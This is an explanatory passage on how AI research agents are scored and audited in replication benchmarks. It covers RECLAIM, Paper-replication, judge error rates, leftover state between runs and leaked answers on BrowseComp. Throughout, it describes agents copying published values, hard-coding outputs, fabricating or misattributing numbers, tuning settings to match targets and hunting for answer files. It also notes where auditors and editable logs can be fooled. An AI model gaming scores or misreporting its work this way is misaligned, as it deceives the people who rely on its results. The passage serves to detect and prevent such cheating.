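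*PaperBenchX* (2026), a set of 93 tasks from UniPat AI in fields such as antenna design and computational chemistry, uses a third arrangement, in which the paper's values stay visible but the agent can't see the exact tolerances, the experts' reference workflow or the scoring criteria. The agent submits a package of code instead of a number. The evaluator restores the package in a clean container with the network off, runs it, and scores only what the rerun produces. The criteria, typically 38 per task, cover the physical model and the execution as well as the final values.

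A clean rerun excludes numbers typed into a report and files left over from earlier work. A rerun alone does not exclude a program written to print 79.4, because it would print the same number again. To exclude that, the criteria must also require the raw simulator output and the analysis that turns it into the reported value. A rerun also can't show how the agent chose its settings. If the agent tuned a setting until the output agreed with the paper, the tuned value is in the code and the rerun will use it again.

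### Evidence bundles

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, address the same problem by making the agent keep records. Their system, Paper-replication, is a set of instructions and checking programs for existing coding agents. They report that an agent with only a prompt often stops partway or treats its own progress reports as evidence. It may also count a figure as a result when the figure was copied from the original paper's source files, or made to look right without using the paper's method.

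The agent first divides the paper into targets, such as a table entry, a curve or a discovered equation. For each target $j$ it has to assemble an evidence bundle,

$$E_j=(\hat{y}_j,R_j,P_j,C_j,G_j).$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the agent's result and $R_j$ is the record of the execution that produced it. $P_j$ is the provenance, which links the result to the code, settings and random seed, and to the passages of the paper that justify the implementation. $C_j$ compares the result with the paper's, and $G_j$ records where it appears in the final report. The agent can mark a target as matched only if every part exists and passes the checks. If data or details are missing, the target stays unmatched and the agent records why.

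The counterfactual test relies mainly on the execution and provenance records. A copied value would have no recorded execution that produced it, and an average taken from the authors' results file would have one that started from their output. The system also computes hashes, short fingerprints of a file's contents, for the paper's figures to recognise copies among the agent's outputs. A redrawn figure has a different hash, and Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that the check can't catch every altered copy. They did not observe any such reuse in their runs.

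The comparison $C_j$ is less secure, because the agent can see the published value when it chooses the acceptance rule for each target. Hans and Bilionis ran the system three times on each of four papers, and found that the runs differed in how they divided a paper into targets and in the rules they used to accept evidence. The system also tells the agent to treat details missing from the paper as hypotheses to test. This is sensible, but if the agent keeps a hypothesis because it makes the output agree with the paper, the agent has fitted a parameter to the published result.

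All twelve runs finished, with all 158 targets matched. The target count adds little, since a run can't finish until every target it has recorded is matched. The bundles are more useful as material for a reviewer, who can see which comparison the agent made and disagree with it.

### Four sets of rules

| System | The agent may use | It may not use or submit | It must record or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
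| *Collider-Bench* | The paper, simulation tools, and public records for details such as bin definitions | Bin values from figures, tables, data repositories or elsewhere | Its code, simulation settings, choices of method and deviations from the paper |
| Science Prediction Universe | Background literature and its own simulations, with searches and downloads through audited tools | The source study, or results from the same type of experiment, whether found or remembered | The step at which a search exposed a forbidden result, and any results it notices itself remembering |
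| RECLAIM | The paper, the target value, and any code, data and weights the authors released | A number echoed from the paper, a constant written into the code, or a substitute measurement presented as the target | What it ran, what it measured, what it changed and what stopped it |
| Paper-replication (Hans and Bilionis) | The paper's source files and the data it provides or cites | The authors' code, copied figures, or results from a substitute method | An evidence bundle for each matched target, and a reason for each unmatched one |

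The same act can be allowed under one test's rules and forbidden under another's. In RECLAIM, an agent is supposed to open the paper's results table to check its baseline, but in Science Prediction Universe, an agent breaks the rules if it opens the source study at all.

RECLAIM supplies the authors' code when it exists, while Hans and Bilionis forbade it in their runs. Forbidding the code makes the task a test of whether the agent can build the method from its description. That is separate from whether a number is the agent's own, because a number the agent gets by running the authors' code passes the counterfactual test under either policy.

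### Disclosed shortcuts

All four systems require agents to report something about how they worked. In RECLAIM, honest reporting also affects the score a failed run gets. Scores range from 0 to 10, and 8 or above counts as a reproduction. An agent that runs the wrong experiment and says so can get 2, but if it presents that experiment's result as the target result, it gets 0. An agent that had to reconstruct the evaluation, ran all of it and disclosed a result far from the target can get 5. A report whose verdict contradicts its own evidence gets 0, even if the agent did produce the number.

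Disclosure is most useful when a deviation may be harmless, because a reviewer who knows about the deviation can check it. Agents often have to patch old code to make it run. The successful agents in Salunkhe and colleagues' study reported such patches and showed that they did not change the graded calculation.

The objection is that a disclosed shortcut still doesn't test the method. An agent that writes "I averaged the authors' results file" is honest, but its 79.4 is no better evidence about the method than a concealed copy would be. RECLAIM's reproduction rate largely avoids this problem, because honesty alone can't raise a run's score to 8. But the main metric, the average score, mixes honesty with ability. An agent that scores 5 on each of ten papers has the same average as one that reproduces five perfectly and is disqualified on the other five, though their reproduction rates are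 0 and 50 per cent respectively.

The small reward may not encourage much honesty either. Suppose an agent could get 2 for disclosing a substitute, or conceal it and get 10 if the auditor missed it and 0 otherwise. Concealment would have the higher expected score if the auditor caught fewer than 80 per cent of such cases. Agents may not reason this way during a run, but developers who trained a model on these scores would be rewarding concealment more than disclosure whenever detection fell below that rate. A builder could instead score the result zero whether or not the agent disclosed the shortcut, and separately publish how often each agent disclosed its shortcuts.

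## Auditing how a number was produced

A good score doesn't show whether the agent itself produced the number. To find out, a person or a language model can trace the submission back through the files and logs from the run.

### From the answer file back to the data

An audit of the 139 from the star-counting task could go like this:

1. The auditor opens the answer file and notes the value and what the agent claims it is, namely the number of stars that dim by more than one per cent.
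2. It looks for the output file that the value came from, and finds a list of 139 star identifiers.
3. It searches the trace for the command that wrote this list, and checks that the list didn't exist before the command ran.
4. It reads the script behind the command. The script should open the brightness measurements, apply the one per cent threshold to the whole sample, and contain no constant that fixes the result. The auditor also checks whether the agent had come across the number 137 by then.
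5. It recomputes what it can. Counting the identifiers takes a second, but repeating the search for dips might take hours.
6. It assigns a verdict and cites the evidence for each link.

The kind of problem depends on where the chain breaks, so an auditor that records only "failed" loses useful detail. If no output file contains 139, the agent may have made it up, or computed it and never saved it. If the list exists but no command wrote it, the agent may have copied it or typed it in. If the script read the wrong table of stars, 139 is a real result, but for a different question.

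Recomputation tests only the steps after the point where it starts. If the agent had typed in the 139 identifiers, counting them would still give 139. An auditor that starts from saved outputs therefore has to check everything earlier using the trace and the code.

### RECLAIM's auditor

In RECLAIM, the benchmark that gives agents the target value, a language model audits every run. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each of the 100 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the results. They froze the rubric (the scoring guide) before grading began, so every agent faced the same standard. The auditor gets the claim, the rubric and the run's files, and has up to 25 rounds of tool use to read files, run commands and write scoring scripts. It is told to treat the agent's report as unverified claims.

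The auditor recomputes results from saved outputs but never repeats the experiment. In one run, an agent evaluated a forecasting model and reported an error of 0.6166, against a target of 0.617. The auditor applied the original authors' averaging code to the agent's saved predictions, got the same value and scored the run 9 out of 10.

A matching number doesn't guarantee a pass. In another run, an agent got exactly the target of 46.3 for an object-detection model, but the auditor gave it a 4 because the target entry described a training run and the agent had evaluated the authors' released model. This seems harsh, because the paper belongs to the Run group, where agents may use the authors' weights.

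The auditor records each violation as a typed flag of low, medium or high severity. One agent fixed a fault in the released code and disclosed the fix, which earned it a low-severity flag. Another agent noticed that the authors' script read the word "False" as true, leaving an option switched on, but still reported the result as a reproduction of the version with the option off. It received two medium-severity flags. Reporting a number copied from the paper is a high-severity violation.

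A program then turns the auditor's findings into a verdict. It sets the score to zero if the auditor raised a high-severity flag, even if the auditor had assigned a higher score. It lowers a score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor also reported no evidence that the code ran. These rules keep the auditor from recording a serious violation and then ignoring it in the score. But the auditor still rates how severe each violation is, and the program can't correct a wrong rating.

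The auditor raised 641 flags. Of these, 421 fell into a catch-all category, "other provenance break". Another 134 concerned measurements on the wrong data split, dataset or scale, and 35 concerned scores that the agent awarded itself or fabricated. The remaining 50 or so were of other kinds, including numbers echoed from the paper. High-severity flags disqualified 53 runs. The auditor gave a score of zero to 55 of the 375 runs it graded, or about 15 per cent.

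That is not the rate of copying, because one of the disqualified agents copied nothing. It replaced a package it couldn't install with its own version and checked that version on a single example, which is poor validation.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 9 | 4 | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5.00 |
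| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.03 |

The table shows how many papers each agent reproduced, according to the auditor. The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They reported 128 successes in total, while the auditor found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and the auditor found 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only 19 and the auditor found 27. Auditing only the reported successes would therefore have missed some real ones.

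RECLAIM's harness saves the command log used as evidence in a folder that the agent can edit, and nothing detects an edit. Salunkhe and colleagues respond by telling the auditor not to trust the folder, but an auditor can't easily spot a false entry that is consistent with everything else. Keeping a copy that the agent can't edit would let the auditor check the log for changes.

### What agreement with human graders measures

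Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Salunkhe and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82 for agreement between the human graders and the auditor on the verdict "reproduced".

F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the runs passed by the auditor that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of the runs passed by the humans that the auditor also passed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

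$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\text{runs both passed}}{\text{runs auditor passed}+\text{runs humans passed}}.$$

The auditor passed 73 runs. Salunkhe and colleagues report neither precision nor recall, and very different combinations would give the same F1:

| Runs humans passed | Runs both passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
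| 61 | 55 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 73 | 60 | 82% | 82% | 0.82 |
| 90 | 67 | 92% | 74% | 0.82 |

The top row describes a lenient auditor and the bottom row a strict one. In the middle row, the auditor passed 13 runs that the humans failed. F1 would be 0.82 whether all 13 were copied results that the auditor missed or all 13 were disagreements about whether a result was close enough.

F1 also leaves out runs that both the auditor and the human grader failed. If the auditor disqualified a run for copying and the human saw an honest miss, their disagreement about the reason doesn't affect F1. A copied result that both accepted as genuine would count as an agreed success and raise F1. This could well happen, since the human graders worked from the same files as the auditor, including logs that an agent could have edited.

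Measuring how often copying goes unnoticed requires runs known to contain it. A builder could produce some deliberately, mix them with honest runs and count how many of the copied runs the auditor finds.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, come closer to testing how well cheating can be detected. They gave agents programming problems in an environment that made it easy to cheat by writing the expected outputs into the program or editing the test files. They looked for cheating with a language-model judge, tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files. They compared these methods with one another and with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

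This is encouraging for audits by language models, but writing the expected outputs into a program is one of the most obvious forms of cheating. Many important cases in science are ambiguous, such as when a setting is tuned until the result agrees with the paper.

Hidden tests may be more useful for scientific tasks than they were for these programming problems, because a builder can test the script that produced a number on new data. The builder of the star-counting task could run the agent's script on another table with a known count of, say, 212. A script written to print 137 would still print 137. This test wouldn't catch an agent that counted properly and then submitted a number from elsewhere, so the builder would also have to check that the script reproduces the submitted number on the original table.

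### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An auditor can be wrong to pass a submitted number even after finding it in the agent's own output. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the numbers in research papers written by AI agents for *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems. A language-model judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. It rarely recorded blatant cheating, such as hard-coded values, but papers failed 52 per cent of its checks on whether they matched their code and 38 per cent of its checks on whether their numbers were traceable.

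Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources by hand. Setting aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Of the other 53, six had no source in the files. The other 47 did occur there, but as something else. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers are of this misattributed kind. Typical errors were:

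- a standard deviation from another run, reported as the error of the proposed method
- a result of the baseline model, reported for the proposed one
- the result from one random seed, reported as the average over three
- an error measured with one kind of input, reported for another.

In a few cases, the only match was an unrelated line. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the files contained 1.57 only as a time in seconds. It seems as likely that such a number was invented and matched by coincidence as that it was misattributed, so 81 per cent may be somewhat too high. The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although both were on the research team and one had revised four labels to fit the written rules.

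The obvious automatic check, which is to search the output files for the number, accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better one that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to it in the file. If $C$ is the set of content words near the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set in the file's label, line and name, the score is

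$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Suppose the sentence has nine content words and the file entry has four, with three in common. Together they contain ten different words, so $s=3/(\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{9})\approx0.32$, well above the required 0.12.

The checker then replaces the number in the sentence with slightly different ones. For an entropy of 0.8749, it tries 0.8747, 0.8751 and eight other nearby values, and it certifies 0.8749 only if none of these decoys scores as high. The decoys show how easily a wrong number can match a plausible label by luck in a file full of similar results.

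The table compares this checker with the simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same extracts as the human annotators.

| Method | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears in any result file | 50 | 158 |
| Checker with context and decoys | 7 | 78 |
| Language model | 19 | about 150 |

The checker's approval is good evidence that a number is traceable, since 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were. But most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too (80 of 126), so a missing certification is little reason to suspect a number. The language model approved nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also mistakenly approved 19 others, all of them misattributed. On claims that nobody had used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable.

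These papers report new research, so they had no hidden reference values to copy. But an agent in a scored run could also misattribute a number, for example by submitting the baseline's accuracy as the full method's, either by mistake or because it was closer to the target. RECLAIM's 134 flags for the wrong split, dataset or scale suggest that similar errors are common in such runs. An auditor should not record such an error as fabrication, because the number came from a real experiment and the files usually don't show why the agent reported it.

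An audit's result also depends on which model is the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the papers with the same prompt and rubric, though in different software. It passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas the original judge had passed 6. Each judge mostly gave the same grades when it graded a paper again, so repeating an audit with the same model would not have revealed the difference. RECLAIM's agents can be compared with one another because one judge graded them all with one frozen rubric, but a different judge might well have found many more or fewer than 73 reproductions.

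### Recording the source with each value

Software usually doesn't save how a number was produced, so auditors have to reconstruct it. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a notebook that records this history, used by both researchers and language-model agents in a materials laboratory.

Penkov and Shen first checked 26 measurements that people had typed into the old version. Thirteen agreed with what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four disagreed, and the software extracted no such quantity for the other nine. One entry gave a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while the software read 8.97 from the file. They could not tell from the database whether the file or the software had changed, or whether somebody had selected different measurements.

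The new version stores the missing information with each value:

- the source file, with a hash that changes if anybody alters the contents
- the program that read the file, and its version
- any choice that affects the result, such as which part of a surface map to use
- for a calculated value, the formula and the stored values that went into it.

For instance, the notebook calculates the wear rate of a coating as

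$$K=\frac{A}{2FN},$$

where $A$ is the cross-section of the worn track, $F$ the force and $N$ the number of rubbing cycles. The stored inputs were an average of 0.00598 square millimetres, 9.81 newtons and 1,000 cycles, which give $3.05\times10^{-7}$ cubic millimetres per newton-millimetre. The notebook does this calculation itself and doesn't accept a finished number from the agent. If somebody later edits the result, the notebook relabels it as a manual entry.

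An automatic check can later extract or calculate every value again and report what has changed. Penkov and Shen had agents record two studies with 46 values, all of which passed this check. A separate script that used none of the notebook's file readers closely reproduced 44 of them from the raw files. The other two matched only to within about 4 and 10 per cent, because the script used a simpler method to choose which data to include.

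A record of every step that led to a number still can't show that the choices in it were fair. The measured height of one coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres, depending on which areas of the surface map the software compared. An agent with access to the published height could try many areas and store only the closest result, which would pass every check. The record would help an auditor only if it also included the attempts the agent discarded.

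Similarly, a hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the notebook stored it, but an agent that made up the data beforehand would also get a valid hash. In a scored run, the harness, rather than the agent, could hash the input data before the run starts and each output file as soon as a command finishes. If it kept the hashes outside the workspace, an auditor could look up which command produced the submitted value and would notice if the agent had edited the file afterwards.

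### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate judge can be wrong about many of the runs it flags, because most runs are honest. Suppose agents fabricate results in 6 per cent of runs, which is close to the share that the judge flagged among Collider-Bench's 364 judged runs. Suppose also that a judge catches 90 per cent of fabricated runs and wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest ones. In 1,000 runs, this gives:

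| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Honest | 28 | 912 | 940 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 54 of the 82 runs it flags, or 66 per cent:

$$\Pr(\text{fabricated}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.06\times0.90}{0.06\times0.90+0.94\times0.03}\approx0.66.$$

The share of the judge's flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent fabricates. If an agent fabricates in 30 per cent of its runs, 93 per cent of the flags would be correct, but if it fabricates in 1 per cent, only 23 per cent would be. The judge would still flag 3 per cent of runs from an agent that never fabricated, so a low rate of flags is not good evidence that an agent sometimes cheats.

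People could read the 82 flagged runs and clear the 28 honest ones, which is much less work than reading all 1,000. But they wouldn't find the six fabricated runs that the judge missed, and a spot check isn't likely to find many of them either. A random sample of 100 unflagged runs would contain none of the six about half the time, which is another reason to test the judge on runs with known copying.

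Requiring two judges to agree would also reduce false alarms. If each had the error rates above and their mistakes were independent, about 98 per cent of their joint flags would be correct, but they would miss 11 fabricated runs instead of 6. Two language models that read the same logs would probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Three ways to score a flagged run

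Benchmarks differ in what they do with a flagged run. Collider-Bench excludes it from the averages, RECLAIM gives it a zero if the violation is serious, and Science Prediction Universe leaves its score unchanged. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts, of which 12 are honest passes, 12 are honest failures, and 6 pass because the agent copied the answer. If the judge flags exactly those six, the pass rates are:

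| Treatment | Runs counted as passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the flagged runs | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Score them as zero | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Leave them unchanged | 18 of 30 | 60% |

As in Cursor's comparison, the right figure depends on the share $p$ of those six tasks that the agent would have passed anyway. Its unaided pass rate is $(12+6p)/30$, which ranges from 40 per cent if it would have failed all six to 60 per cent if it would have passed them all. Excluding the six tasks gives the right answer only if $p$ is one half, the agent's pass rate on its honest runs. Agents in both ReplicationBench and Collider-Bench tended to copy after their own analysis had failed, so $p$ is likely to be low and exclusion probably overstates the pass rate.

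Excluding fabricated runs from the pass rate can reward an agent for fabricating. Suppose two agents can each solve 12 of 30 tasks. One reports its 18 failures and gets a pass rate of 40 per cent. The other makes up a number in 6 of its 18 failures, and the judge catches all six. With those runs excluded, it has 12 passes in 24 runs, or 50 per cent. If it made up a number in all 18 failures and the judge caught every one, only its 12 passes would remain, and its pass rate would be 100 per cent.

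The second agent benefits because the judge caught its invented numbers. If the judge had missed them, most would probably have been far from the reference values and counted as failures. Excluding these runs also inflates average scores, because they would have pulled the average down.

A zero removes this advantage, but it makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. With the error rates above, about a third of the zeros would go to honest runs. If the benchmark counts only passes, a zero also does little to deter an agent that is about to fail from copying, because an honest failure also scores zero. RECLAIM's average score does penalise copying in that situation, since an honest failure usually earns some points.

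Leaving the score unchanged makes sense when a flag is weak evidence. In Science Prediction Universe, for example, taking away credit would have penalized agents for what a search engine happened to list. But if the evidence shows that an agent submitted a copied number, an unchanged score gives the agent full credit for that number.

When people have confirmed the flags, the safest headline figure counts copied results as failures. The benchmark can also publish the three counts behind that figure, which here are 12 honest passes, 12 honest failures and 6 copied results. Readers can then calculate the pass rate another way if they prefer, and can see how many results the agent copied, which none of the three pass rates shows.

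## Earlier runs, shared state and published answer keys

An audit of a single run can miss that the answer came from another run. Suppose an agent finishes the star-counting task and leaves its list of 139 stars in a temporary folder. The next agent finds the list, counts the rows and submits 139. Its trace shows a script that read a file and produced a number. An auditor would have to know which run created the file to see that this agent never searched the measurements.

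Something similar has happened in security tests. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites an AISI report in which one agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used. It notes that the report doesn't show how common this is.

### What a fresh workspace doesn't reset

A harness that starts every run in a new container discards the files in the old one, but it may not reset anything outside the container that both runs can reach.

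Caches are easy to overlook. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues give each run its own workspace, but agents can also write to the host machine's temporary folder and to shared package caches. Sharing a cache saves every agent from downloading the same large libraries, but one agent could leave a file or an altered package there for the next. Salunkhe and colleagues report no such case. A builder can avoid the risk by filling the cache beforehand and making it read-only, or by giving each run a disposable copy.

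Some agents also keep a memory between conversations. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests such agents by writing an identity to a private folder once and then holding 32 conversations. Each conversation starts without the earlier dialogue but loads the same stored state, so starting a new conversation doesn't reset the agent. Some changes are supposed to persist in that benchmark, but one of its follow-up experiments restores the initial state before every answer. A scored run on a scientific task also needs the initial state restored, and the builder has to find out where the memory is, because deleting the container won't clear notes stored on another server.

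Shared services are harder to reset, because an operation may still be under way when the run ends. Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated this with fixed sequences of tool calls and no language model. Run A sent a local service a request to store a value, and the service applied the change 0 to 250 milliseconds later. Run B then began with fresh task files and passed if the service still held B's own starting value at scoring.

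| How the runs used the service | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| Both used the same stored value | 150 of 200 |
| Each run had its own key | 0 of 200 |
| The harness waited for A's write, then reset and checked the value | 0 of 200 |

The 50 unaffected pairs were those with no delay, where B's setup overwrote A's finished write. With any delay, A's write arrived after B's setup and replaced the value. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so the 150 affected pairs don't measure how often real benchmarks have this problem. But the experiment shows that a reset can come too early. A scientific agent could cause the same problem by leaving a simulation running that writes its output after the harness has cleaned the folder.

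Builders can test a reset by comparing snapshots. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) rebuilds each task's environment twice from a clean state and compares the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. This catches an environment that doesn't build the same way twice. To catch changes left over from an earlier run, the builder would also have to reset the environment after an agent has used it and compare the result with the original.

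The builder can also change the answer between runs. Shao and colleagues found 24 tasks with exploitable weaknesses in AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks, and traced 19 of them to hidden state or the evaluation pipeline. They recommend preventing the reuse of state and generating a new secret workload for every measured run. In the star-counting task, the builder could add a different number of artificial dimming stars to each agent's copy of the measurements. If the reset failed and an agent found an answer from an earlier run, that answer would then be wrong.

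Information can also leak between tasks drawn from the same paper, such as the two Collider-Bench tasks based on one CMS search. Giving each task a separate workspace and clearing the agent's memory between tasks prevents this.

In some benchmarks, inherited files are part of the test. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents from software that an earlier agent worked on for up to eight hours. It contains 198 such starting states. Its scores measure how well an agent copes with another agent's unfinished or mistaken work, rather than how well it performs from a clean start.

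### Three repeats that share a file

Testers repeat runs to see how much a score varies by chance, and the usual calculation assumes that the repeats are independent. If each run's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of runs has correlation $r$, the variance of the mean of $n$ runs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

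The first term in the numerator comes from the runs themselves and the second from the pairs.

If an agent passes a task 40 per cent of the time, the variance of a single run is $\sigma^2=0.4\times0.6=0.24$. The mean of three independent runs has a variance of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.28. If the runs share a file that gives them a correlation of $r=0.5$, the variance doubles to 0.16 and the standard error rises to 0.40. The three runs then give as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below $r\sigma^2$. At this correlation, even a thousand runs give slightly less information than two independent ones.

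The published error bars will usually not reveal the problem. Connected runs tend to agree, so the variance a tester measures among them averages only $(1-r)\sigma^2$. A tester who calculated the standard error from that variance would get about 0.20 instead of 0.40.

A leftover answer also raises the average pass rate, an effect the formula doesn't cover. Suppose every passing run leaves its answer where later runs find and use it. The first run still passes 40 per cent of the time, but the second passes 64 per cent and the third 78 per cent, for an average of 61 per cent.

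The effect is larger on measures of reliability. Casheekar and Tangirala give the example of $\tau$-bench, a test of agents that use tools and talk to users, which defines pass$^k$ as the probability that $k$ independent trials all succeed. For three independent runs of this agent, pass$^3$ is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 per cent. With the leftover answer, all three runs pass whenever the first does, so the figure rises to 40 per cent, about six times the agent's true reliability.

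If testers can't separate the runs, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between them or counting connected runs as one unit. In their experiment, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. Grouping makes the error bars more accurate but doesn't correct the inflated average. Readers may not be able to tell whether either step is necessary, because the ten public test protocols that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed documented resets more often than they gave evidence that runs could be scored separately.

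Tasks from the same paper are correlated even when they are fully isolated from each other, since an agent that misreads the paper may fail them all. ReplicationBench has 111 tasks from 20 papers, or about 5.5 per paper. If the correlation within a paper were 0.2, those tasks would give about as much information as 58 independent ones. Testers should therefore calculate uncertainty by paper instead of by task.

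### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

No harness can reset the public web. BrowseComp is a public benchmark of questions that agents answer by searching online, so its testers can't turn the network off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, includes corrections to the model's BrowseComp scores. An improved detection pipeline found more "unintended solutions", in which leaked material helped the model reach an answer. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

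| Model and set-up | Runs flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 more | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them with the leaks blocked, and 8 were still right | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 more | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them with the leaks blocked, and 5 were still right | 82.62% | 82.07% |

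Nine wrong marks lowered Sonnet's score by 0.71 points, which implies about 1,270 questions. The 11 flagged runs in each multi-agent test therefore amount to less than one per cent of the questions. The single-agent counts include only what the original pipeline had missed, and neither pipeline can count leaks it doesn't detect.

The reruns directly measure $p$, the share of copied answers that the model could have found anyway, which Cursor's comparison could only estimate. The share was 8 of 11 for Opus and 5 of 11 for Sonnet. Marking the flagged answers wrong is the same as assuming that $p$ is zero. If Anthropic had marked them wrong in Opus's multi-agent result, the score would have dropped by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

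Both system cards link the corrections to a post on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness can change what an agent looks for. An agent that treats a question as an ordinary request may come across a leaked answer by accident, but one that works out which benchmark the question belongs to could look for that benchmark's answer file.

Agents' searches could also create new leaks. If a website publishes its visitors' queries, or an agent saves notes on a public service, a later agent with the same question may find them. A list of blocked sites made before the tests would not include those pages. Casheekar and Tangirala mention an incident, described by OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which an agent used public services and rebuilt its tools across short-lived test environments. Deleting each environment evidently did not remove everything the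 agent could reuse.

Leaks are much more common on some older benchmarks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a search agent called Tongyi Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 24 per cent of the questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions published in 2022, but for only 1 per cent of those from MedXpertQA, published in 2025. The paper suggests that exam sites and forums have had longer to copy the older questions. When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question, it was right 97.5 per cent of the time. The paper estimates that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 per cent, but this assumes that the groups of questions it compared were equally hard.

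### What RECLAIM's release gives away

Publishing a benchmark lets others check it, but it also puts the answers where agents can find them. Salunkhe and colleagues released RECLAIM's code, dataset, grading rubric and every graded transcript, and set up a website where anyone can read the runs next to their scores.

Outsiders can use this material to decide whether the auditor treated a particular run fairly, or to grade all the runs again with a different judge. Salunkhe and colleagues note that a new run would not follow the same course as the old one, so outsiders can check the published grades only by using the saved runs.

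The public dataset also lists the configuration behind each task's target value, even though agents are supposed to work out that configuration from the paper. For SharpZO, the listing includes the model, the number of training examples and one of the method's settings. A transcript of a successful run would help an agent even more, because it would show which commands worked and how the earlier agent repaired old code.

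The rubric flags runs that consult RECLAIM's own dataset or code repository as "retrieved benchmark answer". If the submitted number depends on what the agent retrieved, the flag is high severity and sets the score to zero. If the agent retrieved something but produced the number by running the experiment, the flag is medium severity.

In the second case, an agent that took the configuration from the dataset and then ran the experiment would have produced its own number by the counterfactual test, since a misprint in the paper's result would not change its measurement. But it would have skipped the part of the task that the missing configuration was meant to test. The rubric allows a score of 8, which counts as a reproduction, for a run with one medium flag if the deviation didn't change the measured quantity. An auditor could reasonably apply that rule here, so a builder who wants to test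 whether agents can read the paper as well as run the code would need a stricter rule.

The flag can't detect whether a model learned from the logs during training. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that agents may have trained on the original authors' code, and that a memorised fix would count as a success. Later models could also train on the logs of these runs, although the four agents in the results could not have trained on logs of their own runs.

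Developers train on only some of the pages they collect, and their selection may favour benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French language models, mixed benchmark questions with ordinary documents and ranked the mixture with four programs that rate text quality. The programs that made training more efficient generally also ranked the benchmark questions higher. If a developer keeps only the top 5 per cent of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about $1/0.05=20$ times as common in the training data. One of the four programs, *Gaperon*'s own, did not noticeably favour the questions, so developers have some control over this.

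### Ways to publish without giving everything away

Builders have several compromises between full release and secrecy. Each depends on different people or systems behaving as expected.

| Compromise | Assumption about agents | Assumption about developers | Cost to outside checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted answers | They don't obtain the key and use it | They don't decrypt the answers for training | Small, if they can get the key |
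| Canary string | They can't open the marked page during a run | They remove marked pages from training data | None |
| Private subset | They can't reach it | They don't train on tasks sent to their models | They can't inspect the tasks |
| Delayed release | They finish all scored runs before the release | They don't get the answers early | They have to wait |
| Yearly rebuilding | They can't find the new answers elsewhere | They trained the model before the new material appeared | They can't easily compare years |

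Encryption keeps readable answers out of search results and ordinary training data. If the builder publishes the key so that anyone can run the evaluator, an agent that can read web pages and run code may be able to decrypt the answers. Restricting the key to approved testers is safer but makes the answers nearly private. Encryption can also make it harder for careful developers to check their training data for benchmark text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes filters that look for sequences of 13 words or word fragments shared between a benchmark and the training data, and a developer needs the readable text to run them.

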